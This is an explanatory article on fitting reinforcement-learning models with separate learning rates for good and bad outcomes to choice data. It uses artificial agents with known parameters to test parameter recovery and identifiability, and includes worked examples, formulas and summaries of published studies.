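# Testing behavioural model fits on artificial agents whose prediction errors are known

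## What a gain–loss asymmetry is and how it is read from choices

A gain–loss asymmetry is any difference in how strongly a learner responds to good and bad outcomes. Psychologists and neuroscientists have looked for such asymmetries in people, monkeys and rodents, and researchers now look for them in AI systems too. To infer an asymmetry from choices, a researcher usually records a long run of choices and outcomes, builds a mathematical model of a learner that could have produced them, and adjusts the model's parameters to predict the choices as well as possible. If the best-fitting version learns faster from gains than from losses, the researcher concludes that the person, animal or machine does too. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* claims that estimates from different contexts and species generally show the same bias towards good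 news. Researchers can use an artificial agent to test whether such conclusions are correct, because the experimenter has set the agent's learning rule and knows its parameters.

### The task and the learning rule

Most of this work uses a bandit task, in which a participant repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two abstract symbols on a screen. Each option pays out with a fixed probability that the participant has to learn by trial and error. In the simplest version, a choice brings either a reward, counted as 1, or nothing, counted as 0.

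The standard model of learning in this task, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, gives each option a value Q, the payoff that the agent currently expects from it. Before the agent has seen any outcome, Q sits at an initial value Q0. After an outcome r, the agent computes the prediction error δ, which is the outcome minus the expected value, and moves the value of the chosen option by a fraction α of that error:

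$$\delta = r - Q, \qquad Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha\,\delta$$

The fraction α is the learning rate. At α = 1 the value becomes the latest outcome, and at α = 0 it never changes. In between, the value is a running average that gives older outcomes less weight.

Values do not yet produce choices, so the model needs a second rule. The common one is the softmax, which turns the gap between two values into a probability of choosing option A:

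$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_A}}{e^{\beta Q_A} + e^{\beta Q_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (Q_A - Q_B)}}$$

The inverse temperature, β, sets how strictly choices follow values. Wilson and Collins (2019) describe its extremes in their tutorial *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*: at β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the agent always takes the option with the higher value. Between these extremes, if A is worth 0.1 more than B, the agent picks A 62% of the time when β is 5 and 88% of the time when β is 20.

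Three trials show the two rules at work. Let α be 0.2 and β be 5, and let both options start at 0.5.

On trial 1 the values are equal, so the agent picks A with probability 0.5. If it picks A and receives a reward of 1, the prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and A's value rises by 0.2 × 0.5 to 0.6.

On trial 2, the agent has a 0.62 probability of choosing A. It picks A again and gets nothing. The prediction error is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, so A's value falls by 0.12 to 0.48.

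On trial 3, option B is still at its starting value of 0.5, which is now slightly higher than the other option's value. The agent picks B, a choice it had a 0.525 probability of making. The choice is rewarded, so the prediction error is 0.5 and B's value rises to 0.6. The agent will now choose B about 65% of the time.

### Separate rates for good and bad news

The agent above learns at the same rate, α, from positive and negative prediction errors. To let the rates differ, the modeller replaces α with α+ for positive errors and α− for negative ones. An agent has a learning asymmetry when the two rates differ, and a positivity bias when α+ is larger for the option it chose. Gain–loss asymmetry is a broader term, since an agent could also favour gains because it gives them more weight before any learning takes place.

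Unequal rates change more than the speed of learning. They change where the values end up. Take an option that pays half the time, and an agent with α+ = 0.4 and α− = 0.1. Suppose the option's value has reached 0.8. A reward now raises it by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and a miss lowers it by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Rewards and misses are equally common, so the average change is zero and the value hovers around 0.8, although the option is worth 0.5. With the rates swapped it would hover around 0.2. In general, for an option that pays with probability p, the resting point is

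$$Q^* = \frac{p\,\alpha^+}{p\,\alpha^+ + (1-p)\,\alpha^-}$$

Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) call this a stochastic fixed point in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, and point out that it depends only on the ratio of the two rates. An agent with rates of 0.04 and 0.01 would also drift to 0.8, but more slowly and with smaller swings around it.

### What fitting a model means

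Researchers estimate α+ and α− by maximum likelihood, because a list of choices doesn't show these values directly. For a given set of parameters, they compute the probability of each observed choice, taking into account all earlier choices and outcomes. They multiply these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole sequence, then search for the parameters that make it largest.

The table gives the probability of each choice in the three trials above under two candidate settings, both with β = 5 and starting values of 0.5.

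| Trial | Choice | Outcome | α+ = α− = 0.2 | α+ = 0.4, α− = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0.622 | 0.731 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0.525 | 0.343 |
| Product | | | 0.163 | 0.125 |

Equal rates fit these choices better. Unequal rates make the second choice more probable, because the first reward raises A's value further, but they make the third choice less probable by a larger factor. An agent with α− = 0.1 barely lowers A's value after the miss, so it would usually choose A again. If the participant had chosen A a third time, the products would have been 0.148 for equal rates and 0.240 for unequal rates, and the unequal rates would have fit better. Repeating an option after a bad outcome therefore lowers the estimate of α−. That is reasonable if the participant gives bad outcomes less weight, but less so if the participant tends to repeat choices regardless of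 outcome (perseveration).

Three choices are too few to estimate the parameters well, and real experiments have around a hundred or more. Multiplying 96 probabilities of one half gives a number near 10⁻²⁹, so software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which leaves the best parameters unchanged. A search algorithm starts from a guess and adjusts the parameters to increase the likelihood. It can stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest, so Wilson and Collins recommend repeating the search from many starting points. Some researchers also add a prior, a term that pulls the estimates towards expected values, and the method is then called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation.

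A model with two learning rates contains the one-rate model as a special case, so its best fit can never be worse. Researchers therefore penalise the extra parameter when they compare the two, often with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC is twice the negative log-likelihood plus the natural logarithm of the number of choices for each parameter, and lower values are better. With 96 choices, a second learning rate adds about 4.6 points, so the two-rate model scores better only if it reduces twice the negative log-likelihood by more than that.

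### The study that made the asymmetry prominent

Earlier experiments had found that people revise beliefs about their own future, such as their risk of an illness, more readily after good news than after bad. Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, tested whether the same happens with meaningless symbols and small sums of money. Participants chose between the symbols in four fixed pairs, each shown 24 times. In two pairs, one symbol paid on 75% of trials and the other on 25%. In a third pair both symbols paid on 25% of trials, and in the fourth both paid on 75%. Fifty people did the task in a brain scanner and won either €0.50 or nothing on each choice. Another 35 did it without scanning, in a version where they lost €0.50 whenever the chosen symbol did not pay.

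The two-rate model fit better in both groups. Among the 50, the average estimates were α+ = 0.36 and α− = 0.22, and the average BIC fell from 99.4 with one rate to 93.6 with two. Among the 35, the estimates were 0.45 and 0.18, and BIC fell from 97.6 to 89.8. The improvement in prediction is modest. In the larger group, the reported likelihoods imply a typical probability of about 0.63 per observed choice with one learning rate and 0.66 with two.

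The averages also hide a difference between two halves of the sample. For half of the fifty participants, the one-rate model had the better BIC, and their two estimated rates were nearly equal (0.45 and 0.41). The other half, the optimists, had rates of 0.27 for good surprises and 0.04 for bad ones. Lefebvre and colleagues took this to mean that the optimists neglected bad news rather than exaggerating good news, but they advised caution about the absolute sizes of the rates because the optimists' choices were also less noisy.

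Lefebvre and colleagues supported this with a pattern visible in the raw choices. In the pair where both symbols paid only 25% of the time, the optimists chose their favourite symbol on 73% of trials, and the other participants chose theirs on 62%. The resting-point formula suggests why. With α+ four times α−, the estimated value of an option that pays 25% of the time hovers around 0.57. An untried option starts at 0.5, so the agent has no reason to switch. With equal rates, the estimate sinks towards 0.25, and the other symbol soon looks better. In simulations using the optimists' fitted parameters, the two-rate model chose the favourite on 69% of trials and the one-rate model on only 59%. This is decent evidence against the plain one-rate model but weaker evidence for unequal rates, since anything else that makes people stick with a symbol would also raise the share of trials on which they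 choose their favourite.

### Full feedback and confirmation bias

Lefebvre and colleagues left open whether good outcomes count for more because they are good or because they show that the participant chose well. With partial feedback, where participants see only the outcome of the option they chose, a reward is always both a good outcome and a sign that the participant chose well.

Full feedback helps distinguish a bias towards good outcomes from a bias towards outcomes that support the participant's choice. The participant also sees what the unchosen option would have paid, and the model updates that option's value from its own prediction error. The model can then have four learning rates, one for positive errors (α+) and one for negative errors (α−) on each of the chosen and unchosen options. If good outcomes count for more simply because they are good, α+ should exceed α− for both options.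 If outcomes count for more when they support the choice, α+ should exceed α− for the chosen option, but α− should exceed α+ for the unchosen one, because a worse-than-expected outcome there supports the choice. This second pattern is called confirmation bias.

These produce quite different learners. Suppose one option pays 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the agent has settled on the better one. If positive errors count four times as much as negative ones everywhere, the two values end up near 0.86 and 0.73. If confirming outcomes count four times as much as disconfirming ones, they end up near 0.86 and 0.14. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz found in simulations that agents with some confirmation bias collected more reward than unbiased ones when choices were noisy, because noise is less likely to overturn a large difference in value. With too much bias, agents could get stuck on the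 worse option.

Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, ran the experiment with 20 people on partial feedback and another 20 on full feedback, each making 192 choices. The partial-feedback group showed the familiar positivity bias. In the full-feedback group, α+ was larger for the chosen option and α− was larger for the unchosen one, as confirmation bias predicts. A model with just two rates, for confirming and disconfirming outcomes, had the lowest, and so best, BIC at 155.0. A model with four separate rates scored 162.0, and one with a parameter for repeating choices scored 165.2. A model that separated only positive from negative errors fit much worse, at 180.7, though the samples are small.

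### Why the estimates need an outside check

The researchers in these experiments never observed a learning rate, even with brain imaging. Lefebvre and colleagues computed prediction errors from their fitted model, then looked for brain regions whose activity followed them. They found a stronger signal in the optimists' striatum, a region central to reward processing. But in their task every win was a positive error and every miss a negative one, so, as they acknowledge, the difference could lie in the response to outcomes rather than to errors.

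The fitting procedure returns values for α+ and α− however the participant actually learns. If the participant does something the model leaves out, the model's parameters absorb the effect. The fit can therefore show a bias that the participant doesn't have. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) shows that the standard fit finds both a positivity bias and a confirmation bias in an agent that updates its beliefs by unbiased Bayesian inference.

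Lefebvre and colleagues checked their method by simulating choices from models with known parameters and refitting the models to those choices. They reported that the procedure returned the right values. Wilson and Collins treat this check, called parameter recovery, as a crucial part of any such analysis. It uses simulated choices because their true parameter values are available for comparison. Wilson and Collins also warn that success is a best case, since the process behind human behaviour is probably far more complex than any model a researcher fits to it. When the simulated agent and the fitted model share the same equations, good recovery shows that the procedure can find an asymmetry of the kind the model describes. It does not show what result the procedure would give for an agent with equal learning rates and some other quirk. Finding that out requires building such an agent and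 fitting its choices as if they were a person's.

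## Building an agent whose asymmetry is known, and what its choices can reveal

An artificial learner for this purpose is a short computer program. The programmer has to specify the task, the rewards, the update rule, the choice rule and the random seed. The task consists of the options, their payoff probabilities and any changes in those probabilities during the run. The rewards are the values the program assigns to outcomes, which can differ from the amounts shown on the screen. The update and choice rules are the equations for learning and choosing, with a number in place of every parameter. The seed starts the computer's random number generator, and a program run twice from the same seed makes the same choices.

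Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, built several such agents. Some had α+ = 0.5 and α− = 0.2, some had these rates swapped, and some learned from every error at a rate of 0.5 but tended to repeat their choices (φ = 1.5). The agents played sessions of 96 trials with three kinds of option pair. In the first, both options gave a reward 50% of the time. In the second, one gave a reward 25% of the time and the other 75%. In the third, the probabilities started at 17% and 83% and swapped after 12 trials.

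On each trial, the program can record the value of both options, the probability of choosing each, the choice, the outcome, what that outcome was worth to the agent, the prediction error and the updated value. A researcher studying a person would observe only the choice and the outcome. The researcher can also draw the payoffs of both options for every trial before the run starts, so that two agents with different rules face the same payoffs. Any difference between their choices then comes from the rules or from the random draws in the choice rule.

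*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) divides an experiment into a task model, an agent model and a data model. The task model describes the environment. In the paper's bandit task, one button gives a reward with probability s and the other with probability 1 − s, and s takes a new random value in each block of 30 trials. The agent model turns past choices and outcomes into a decision. The data model describes how that decision becomes the action the experimenter sees. The bandit agents always decide on the option with the higher value, but the action differs from the decision with some fixed probability, like a slip of the finger.

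Because an agent's decision is distinct from its action, the builder must specify where randomness occurs. A softmax agent chooses the lower-valued option less often as the gap between two values grows, whereas an agent with a fixed slip rate slips equally often whatever the gap. Ostwald and colleagues distinguish such slips from deliberate exploration, which they would include in the agent model.

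In Ostwald and colleagues' code, one central routine can run the experiment with people, simulate an artificial participant and compute the probability of each observed choice for the fit. Sharing the routine prevents accidental differences between the experiment and the model. But a coding mistake in the update would affect both the simulated choices and the fit, so the fit might still return the right parameters. Recomputing a few logged prediction errors by hand would catch such a mistake.

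### How much the experimenter knows

Artificial agents differ in how much of this record exists.

| Agent | Rewards | Rule linking outcomes to choices | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written agent | Chosen by the builder | Explicit in the program | Available for every trial |
| Trained network | Chosen by the trainer | Implicit in the weights | Available, at most, for the training procedure |
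| System known only by its outputs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Trained networks are easy to overrate as test cases. Suppose an engineer trains a network on many bandit tasks and then freezes its weights. The network can still respond to wins and losses because it carries activity from one trial to the next. Any prediction errors the engineer logged during training belong to the procedure that adjusted the weights, and the finished network need not compute anything like them when it chooses. Ostwald and colleagues remark that researchers have repeatedly shown that artificial neural networks can implement Rescorla–Wagner rules, but to establish that a particular trained network does so, someone would have to find the rule in its weights and activity.

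When we know a system only by its outputs, as with a person or a commercial language model, we have no known α to compare with an estimate. The strict test of a fitting method therefore needs a hand-written agent.

### Two places where an asymmetry can sit

An agent can respond more strongly to losses because a loss is worth more to it, or because it learns faster from disappointments. The first is a matter of reward weights (w+ and w−), and the second of learning rates. For a task where a gain is +1 and a loss is −1, the two updates look like this:

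| | Unequal reward weights | Unequal learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of a gain | w+ | 1 |
| Worth of a loss | −w− | −1 |
| Prediction error δ | Worth of the outcome − Q | Worth of the outcome − Q |
| New value | Q + αδ | Q + α+δ if δ is positive, Q + α−δ if δ is negative |
| Resting value when gains and losses are equally likely | (w+ − w−) / 2 | (α+ − α−) / (α+ + α−) |

An agent that weighs losses more heavily can at first be impossible to tell apart from one that learns faster from them. Suppose one agent counts losses double (w+ = 1, w− = 2) and learns at α = 0.2, while another weighs gains and losses equally but has α+ = 0.2 and α− = 0.4. Starting from zero, a loss takes both agents' values to −0.4, and a gain then brings both to −0.12. A second loss separates them slightly, to −0.50 and −0.47. The difference grows large over a long run of losses. After ten straight losses from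 the start, the agent with double-weighted losses would be at −1.79, approaching its limit of −2, and the agent with unequal rates would be at −0.99, close to its limit of −1.

*Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* fits several models, including one with separate learning rates for rewards and punishments, one with separate sensitivities to them, and one with both. In these models, the participant estimates the probabilities of reward and punishment separately. Each learning rate applies to one type of outcome, unlike α+ and α−, which apply to positive and negative prediction errors.

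The sign of an outcome and the sign of its error often disagree. If an option's value is −0.5 and the agent gets nothing, the error is +0.5 and α+ applies. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* therefore fits separate learning rates for positive and negative errors on reward trials and on punishment trials, and counts an omitted punishment as a positive error. An agent with w− = 0 can still learn from losses because, as *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* points out, a punishment worth zero still acts as a punishment when the agent expected something better. If the agent expects 0.5 and gets an outcome worth 0, the error is −0.5 and it becomes less likely to repeat the choice. To make an agent indifferent to worse-than-expected outcomes, the builder has to set α− to zero.

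### How an old outcome fades

The two kinds of asymmetry also leave different traces of the past. With one learning rate, the value of an option after n choices of it is a weighted sum of its starting value and all its outcomes. Ostwald and colleagues give this closed form for their learner. With u for the worth of an outcome, it reads

$$Q_n = (1-\alpha)^n\,Q_0 + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{n} (1-\alpha)^{\,n-j}\,u_j$$

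Each further choice of the option multiplies the influence of earlier outcomes by 1 − α, whatever the later outcomes are. Reward weights change the u's but not the multipliers, so a loss with double weight starts with twice the influence of a gain and fades at the same rate.

With unequal learning rates, an earlier outcome's influence on an option's value is multiplied by 1 − α+ after each positive prediction error and by 1 − α− after each negative one. For example, if α+ = 0.4 and α− = 0.1 in a task that pays 1 or nothing, a reward initially has a weight of 0.4 in the option's value. After two unrewarded choices of that option, its weight is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324, more than twice the 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 that remains after two more rewards.

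Katahira (2018) identified this dependence on later outcomes as the difference between unequal learning rates and the standard rule. Sugawara and Katahira draw on that analysis when they note that a positivity bias makes an agent repeat its choices more.

The difference matters when researchers use regression to predict each choice from a weighted sum of recent outcomes. *The relation between reinforcement learning parameters and the influence of reinforcement history* (2015) describes how these regressions relate to learning models. Separate coefficients for gains and losses can approximate unequal reward weights, but the researcher must add terms for combinations of outcomes to represent a gain whose influence depends on what came after it.

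### Different agents that make the same choices

Some facts about an agent cannot be inferred from its choices. Ostwald and colleagues prove this for two of their bandit agents. The first is a Bayesian learner, which keeps a full probability distribution over s and updates it by the rules of probability. The second is a Rescorla–Wagner learner whose learning rate falls with experience, from 1/3 after the first outcome to 1/4 after the second, and so on. Given the same history, the two always hold the same expected payoffs and make the same decisions, so no amount of choice data could distinguish them.

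A more troublesome equivalence affects reward weights. An agent with a softmax choice rule keeps the same choice probabilities on every trial if the worth u of every outcome becomes cu + k, the starting value Q0 becomes cQ0 + k, and the inverse temperature β becomes β/c, where c is any positive number and k is any number.

The proof takes two steps. Suppose that at some point each value Q′ in the new agent equals cQ + k, where Q is the corresponding value in the old one. This holds at the start by construction. After an outcome, the new prediction error is

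$$\delta' = (cu + k) - (cQ + k) = c\,\delta$$

so the updated value is cQ + k + αcδ, which equals c(Q + αδ) + k. The relation between old and new values therefore holds after every update. The gap between the two options' values is always c times as large as before, since k cancels out. The softmax multiplies that gap by β/c instead of β, and the c cancels as well.

For example, a loss-averse agent values a gain at +1 and a loss at −2, starts both options at 0 and has β = 3. An optimistic agent values a gain at +1 and a loss at −1, starts both options at 1/3 and has β = 4.5. These are the same agent under c = 2/3 and k = 1/3. The table shows both over three trials with α = 0.3.

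| Choice and outcome | Loss-averse: error | Loss-averse: values of A and B | Optimistic: error | Optimistic: values of A and B | Probability of choosing A next (both agents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.00, 0.00 | | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A, loss | −2.00 | −0.60, 0.00 | −1.33 | −0.07, 0.33 | 0.14 |
| B, gain | 1.00 | −0.60, 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.07, 0.53 | 0.06 |
| B, loss | −2.30 | −0.60, −0.39 | −1.53 | −0.07, 0.07 | 0.35 |

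The two agents' choice probabilities agree in every row, even though their internal records differ. Running both agents from one seed with the same payoffs is a good check on the program, because they should make identical choices throughout, up to rounding.

A psychologist who saw these choices could describe their source as someone who minds losses twice as much as gains, or as someone who treats them evenly and begins with mild optimism. Both descriptions are correct as far as the data go. Nor is a factor of two special. Any loss weight w−, with w+ = 1 and Q0 = 0, gives the same choices as even weights with

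$$Q_0' = \frac{w^- - 1}{w^- + 1}, \qquad \beta' = \beta\,\frac{1 + w^-}{2}$$

An agent that counts losses triple thus matches an even-handed agent that starts at 0.5 and has twice the β.

Apart from the learning rates, choices in a two-outcome task can determine only two quantities. The first is the position of the starting value, Q0, between the loss and the gain, which is two thirds of the way up from the loss for both agents in the table. The second is β times the distance between the outcomes, which is 3 × 3 = 9 for the loss-averse agent and 4.5 × 2 = 9 for the optimistic one. These two quantities don't determine the loss weight, so a researcher who reports a loss weight has assumed something about Q0, whether or not the assumption is stated.

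Even the position of the starting value affects choices only early on. With α = 0.3, an option's starting value has less than 3% of its original influence after ten choices of that option. From then on, a larger loss weight only widens the gap between the values, which has the same effect on choices as a higher β. Long sessions with two outcomes therefore provide almost no extra information about loss weighting, though they do help estimate the learning rates.

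Assumptions about Q0 usually come from convention. *Action initiation and punishment learning differ from childhood to adolescence* codes rewards as 1 and punishments as −1 and starts the values at 0, on the grounds that this is the midpoint and reflects the participants' initial lack of knowledge. This is sensible, but a participant could equally well arrive expecting to win more often than lose, and we could not tell from the choices alone whether they had that expectation or a greater dislike of losing.

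This argument applies to the softmax, and choices made under other rules can reveal even less. An agent that chooses the higher-valued option, except for errors at a fixed rate, responds only to the order of the two values. Multiplying all its rewards and its starting value by the same positive factor doesn't change its behaviour, and no other parameter has to compensate. Adding perseveration to the softmax as a separate term φ, outside the product of β and the values, doesn't distinguish the two agents either, because the term is the same for both.

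Statisticians call a model unidentified when different parameter settings make identical predictions. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* gives the standard learning rule with a softmax as one example.

### What a neutral outcome adds

Adding a third outcome that is neither a gain nor a loss makes loss weighting measurable. If the loss-averse agent has an outcome worth 0 as well as its +1 and −2, the transformation that turned it into the optimistic agent moves that neutral outcome to 1/3. To make the same choices, the optimistic agent would therefore have to value the neutral outcome as a small gain. If the researcher fixes the neutral outcome's value at zero for both agents, k must be zero, which rules out the optimistic agent as a rival explanation. Only c remains free, and it scales gains and losses by the same factor, so the ratio of w−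 to w+ is fixed at 2.

Treating the neutral outcome as zero is still an assumption, though a milder one than an assumption about Q0. The choices directly show that the loss lies twice as far below the neutral outcome as the gain lies above it, and this ratio holds under any c and k. Calling it a loss weight of 2 requires that the outcome be neutral for the learner. Someone who expected to be paid and got nothing may not see it that way. The agent also has to learn from neutral outcomes as it does from the others. If the program skips the update whenever nothing happens, the neutral outcome never enters a value and can't serve as a reference point for the gain and the loss.

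Forgetting has a similar effect. Suppose the value of the unchosen option decays towards zero by a fraction f on each trial. In the transformed agent this gives (1 − f)(cQ + k), but equivalence requires c(1 − f)Q + k. The two differ by fk, so the agents are no longer equivalent unless k is zero. With f = 0.2, the loss-averse agent still has a 14% chance of choosing A after the table's first loss, because its value for B was already zero. The optimistic agent's value for B decays from 0.33 to 0.27, which raises its chance of choosing A to 18%.

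Forgetting towards zero therefore identifies the loss weight even with two outcomes, but the result can be trusted only if zero is the right target. If values drift towards Q0 instead, the target shifts along with everything else and the full ambiguity returns.

### Why learning rates are in a better position

The transformation preserves a learning asymmetry. Since c is positive, every prediction error keeps its sign, so α+ and α− keep their values and apply on the same trials as before. No choice of reward weights, starting value or β can make an agent with unequal rates behave like one with equal rates, because none of these makes an old outcome's influence depend on later outcomes, as unequal rates do. The same holds for full feedback, as long as all outcomes are transformed with the same c and k.

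Some researchers score a win as 1 and a miss as 0 and start the values at 0.5. Scoring them as 1 and −1 and starting at 0 gives the same model, with the same α+ and α− but half the β. Changing the outcome codes and leaving Q0 at 0.5 would produce a different model. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* reports simulations in which leaving out the learner's initial expectation affected the estimated asymmetry.

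A researcher can work out the signs and relative sizes of the prediction errors from choices, but not their absolute sizes, because c multiplies all of them. Even a perfect fit therefore guarantees only a correlation near 1 between the fitted errors and those in the agent's log, and the values could still be off by a constant factor.

All this assumes unlimited data and the right model. In a real data set, the learning rates can still be hard to estimate. *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, for instance, mentions that learning rates and inverse temperature can trade off in some restricted conditions. Two parameter settings that are distinguishable in principle may then predict nearly the same choices.

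### Reward weights estimated from people's choices

In *Decision-Making Based on Emotional Images* (2011), Katahira, Fujimura and colleagues measured reward weights for outcomes with no obvious numerical value. On each of 600 trials, a participant chose a green or a blue square and then saw a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant photograph. The probability of each type depended on the chosen square and changed across seven blocks. The 17 participants included in the analysis rated the pictures almost symmetrically on a scale from −4 to 4, with averages of 2.66 for the pleasant pictures and −2.41 for the unpleasant ones.

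The fitted models had one learning rate and set a neutral picture's value to zero. The best model also gave pleasant and unpleasant pictures their own free values. On average, the learning rate was 0.62, the value of a pleasant picture was 0.75 and that of an unpleasant one was −2.19. Unpleasant pictures thus influenced choices almost three times as much as pleasant ones, although participants had rated the two kinds as about equally strong. Katahira and colleagues took this as a sign that the emotion people report can differ from its effect on their later behaviour.

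The neutral pictures make the ratio meaningful. Q0 was also zero, so the model assigned an untried square the same value as a neutral picture. This hardly matters at the average learning rate, because the weight of a square's starting value falls below 1% after the square has been chosen five times.

The absolute values rest on a different assumption, that β = 1, because the softmax in these models had no β. A person with the same relative feelings about the pictures who chose more consistently, with β = 2, would get values of 1.5 and −4.38. Differences between people in either value can therefore reflect how consistently they chose. Katahira and colleagues found no significant correlations between either value and participants' mood scores, but even a strong correlation would have been ambiguous for this reason. The ratio of the two values would have been a safer measure.

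One block compares the two weights almost directly. The green square led to a pleasant picture 40% of the time, an unpleasant one 40% of the time and a neutral one 20% of the time, while the blue square always led to a neutral picture. Equal weights and equal learning rates would make the squares about equally attractive. As a group, participants preferred the blue square, as a larger weight on unpleasant pictures would predict. But individually, ten significantly preferred the blue square and seven the green.

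That preference cannot show which kind of asymmetry produced it. An agent with even weights and α− larger than α+ would also come to undervalue the mixed square, since each unpleasant picture would change the square's value more than a pleasant one would. None of the six learning models in the comparison let the learning rate differ between positive and negative errors, so the whole asymmetry had to appear in the picture values.

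## Refitting the model that generated the data

A fitting method should work when the fitted model has the same equations as the agent and only the parameter values are unknown, but the estimates can still be wrong because choices are partly random. A few hundred choices usually leave a range of parameter values that explain the data almost equally well. A recovery test measures how far the estimates are from the true values and whether they tend to err in one direction.

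### The procedure

1. Choose the true values. A researcher can lay them out on a grid, draw them at random or take them from fits to real participants.
2. Simulate. The agent goes through the planned experiment, with the same number of trials, payoffs and feedback. Many runs with different seeds are needed, since any single run may be unusual.
3. Fit the model to the simulated choices, with the same code, parameter limits, priors and number of starting points as for the real data.
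4. Compare the estimates with the true values, both for each parameter and for the quantity of interest, here α+ − α−.

The task and true parameter values chosen for the simulated agents can determine the result. Sugawara and Katahira concluded from simulations that a hybrid model, which allows both a learning asymmetry and perseveration, can tell the two apart. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, re-examined such fits with data from ten published experiments and were less confident that it can. They point out that the earlier simulations used a particular task design and drew the true values from chosen distributions. They instead gave their agents parameter values fitted to each experiment's participants and simulated them on the same task those participants had faced.

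### Judging the estimates

Researchers often summarise recovery by the correlation between true and estimated values across simulated agents. Two other measures are the mean bias (the average of estimate minus truth) and the mean absolute error (the average size of the error, ignoring its direction). The correlation can be nearly perfect while the bias is large enough to ruin a study. The table shows five invented agents, each of which learns equally from good and bad news.

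| Agent | True α+ and α− | Estimated α+ | Estimated α− | Estimated α+ − α− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The correlation between the estimates and the true values is 0.99 for both rates. But the estimates of α+ are 0.03 too high on average and those of α− are 0.05 too low, so every agent appears to have a positivity bias, of 0.08 on average. This bias would be significant in a t-test (p ≈ 0.005). The correlation is high despite these errors because adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change it.

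The correlation also depends on how widely the true values are spread. Suppose the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is about 0.94. If the true rates have a standard deviation of only 0.1, as they might in a group of similar people, the same errors give a correlation of 0.71. A wide grid of true values therefore makes a method look better at ranking real participants than it would be.

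In *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation*, Molina-Sanchez, Missiroli and colleagues (2026) had participants lift boxes with and without a suit that assists the elbow. In one task, participants predicted over 70 trials whether a labelled box would be heavy or light. The fitted model had one learning rate, and the paper reports both the correlation (0.933) and the mean absolute error (0.105) from its recovery test. That is good enough to separate slow learners from fast ones. But Vidal-Perez and colleagues put the average learning asymmetry across their ten experiments at about 0.1, so an error of this size in a single rate would be as large as the effect asymmetry researchers are looking for.

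A further check is the correlation between estimation errors. To measure it, a researcher simulates the same agent many times and looks at whether α+ tends to come out too high when α− does. This matters because the uncertainty of a difference depends on how the two errors move together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha^+ - \hat\alpha^-) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha^+) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha^-) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\alpha^+, \hat\alpha^-)$$

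If the estimate of each rate has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their difference is 0.10 when the estimation errors correlate at 0.5, 0.14 when they are uncorrelated and 0.17 when they correlate at −0.5. The same precision on each rate can therefore give a decent or a poor estimate of the asymmetry, depending on how the errors correlate.

### Why learning rates and β trade off

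Errors in the fitted learning rate, α, and in β are usually linked. A softmax agent's preference depends on β times the difference between the options' values, and early in learning that difference is roughly proportional to α. Halving α and doubling β therefore leaves the agent's early choices almost unchanged. The table gives the probability of choosing option A after a run of rewards from A, with both options' values starting at 0.5.

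| Rewards in a row | α = 0.2, β = 5 | α = 0.1, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.721 |
| 5 | 0.843 | 0.886 |
| 10 | 0.903 | 0.963 |

After one reward the agents behave identically, and telling 0.711 from 0.721 with any confidence would take several thousand choices made after exactly two rewards. The agents differ more in later trials, because by then an option's learned value has settled near its true payoff whatever the learning rate, and β alone sets how consistently the agent chooses. An experiment that shows each pair of symbols 24 times and then moves on to new ones has fairly few of these informative late trials.

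With two learning rates, an overestimate of β tends to lower both. Suppose the true rates are 0.4 and 0.1 and the fit puts β a quarter too high. The estimated rates might then be near 0.32 and 0.08. The difference has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.24, but the ratio is still four to one. This is one reason to report the normalised asymmetry, (α+ − α−)/(α+ + α−), as well as the difference. It is 0.6 in both cases. However, it exaggerates trivial differences when both rates are close to zero. For example, rates of 0.02 and 0.01 give a value of 0.33.

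### Recovering a single learning rate

Ostwald and colleagues ran a recovery test on their bandit learner with a constant learning rate and a fixed slip rate. They crossed nine learning rates from 0.1 to 0.9 with nine slip rates from 0 to 0.5, and simulated 60 data sets of 300 trials for each combination. The fit recovered learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3 acceptably as long as the slip rate stayed below 0.4. At higher slip rates, the estimates were biased, and model comparison favoured a model that chooses at random. For true learning rates above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with the true rate and depended mostly on the slip rate. The fit recovered the slip rate with negligible bias.

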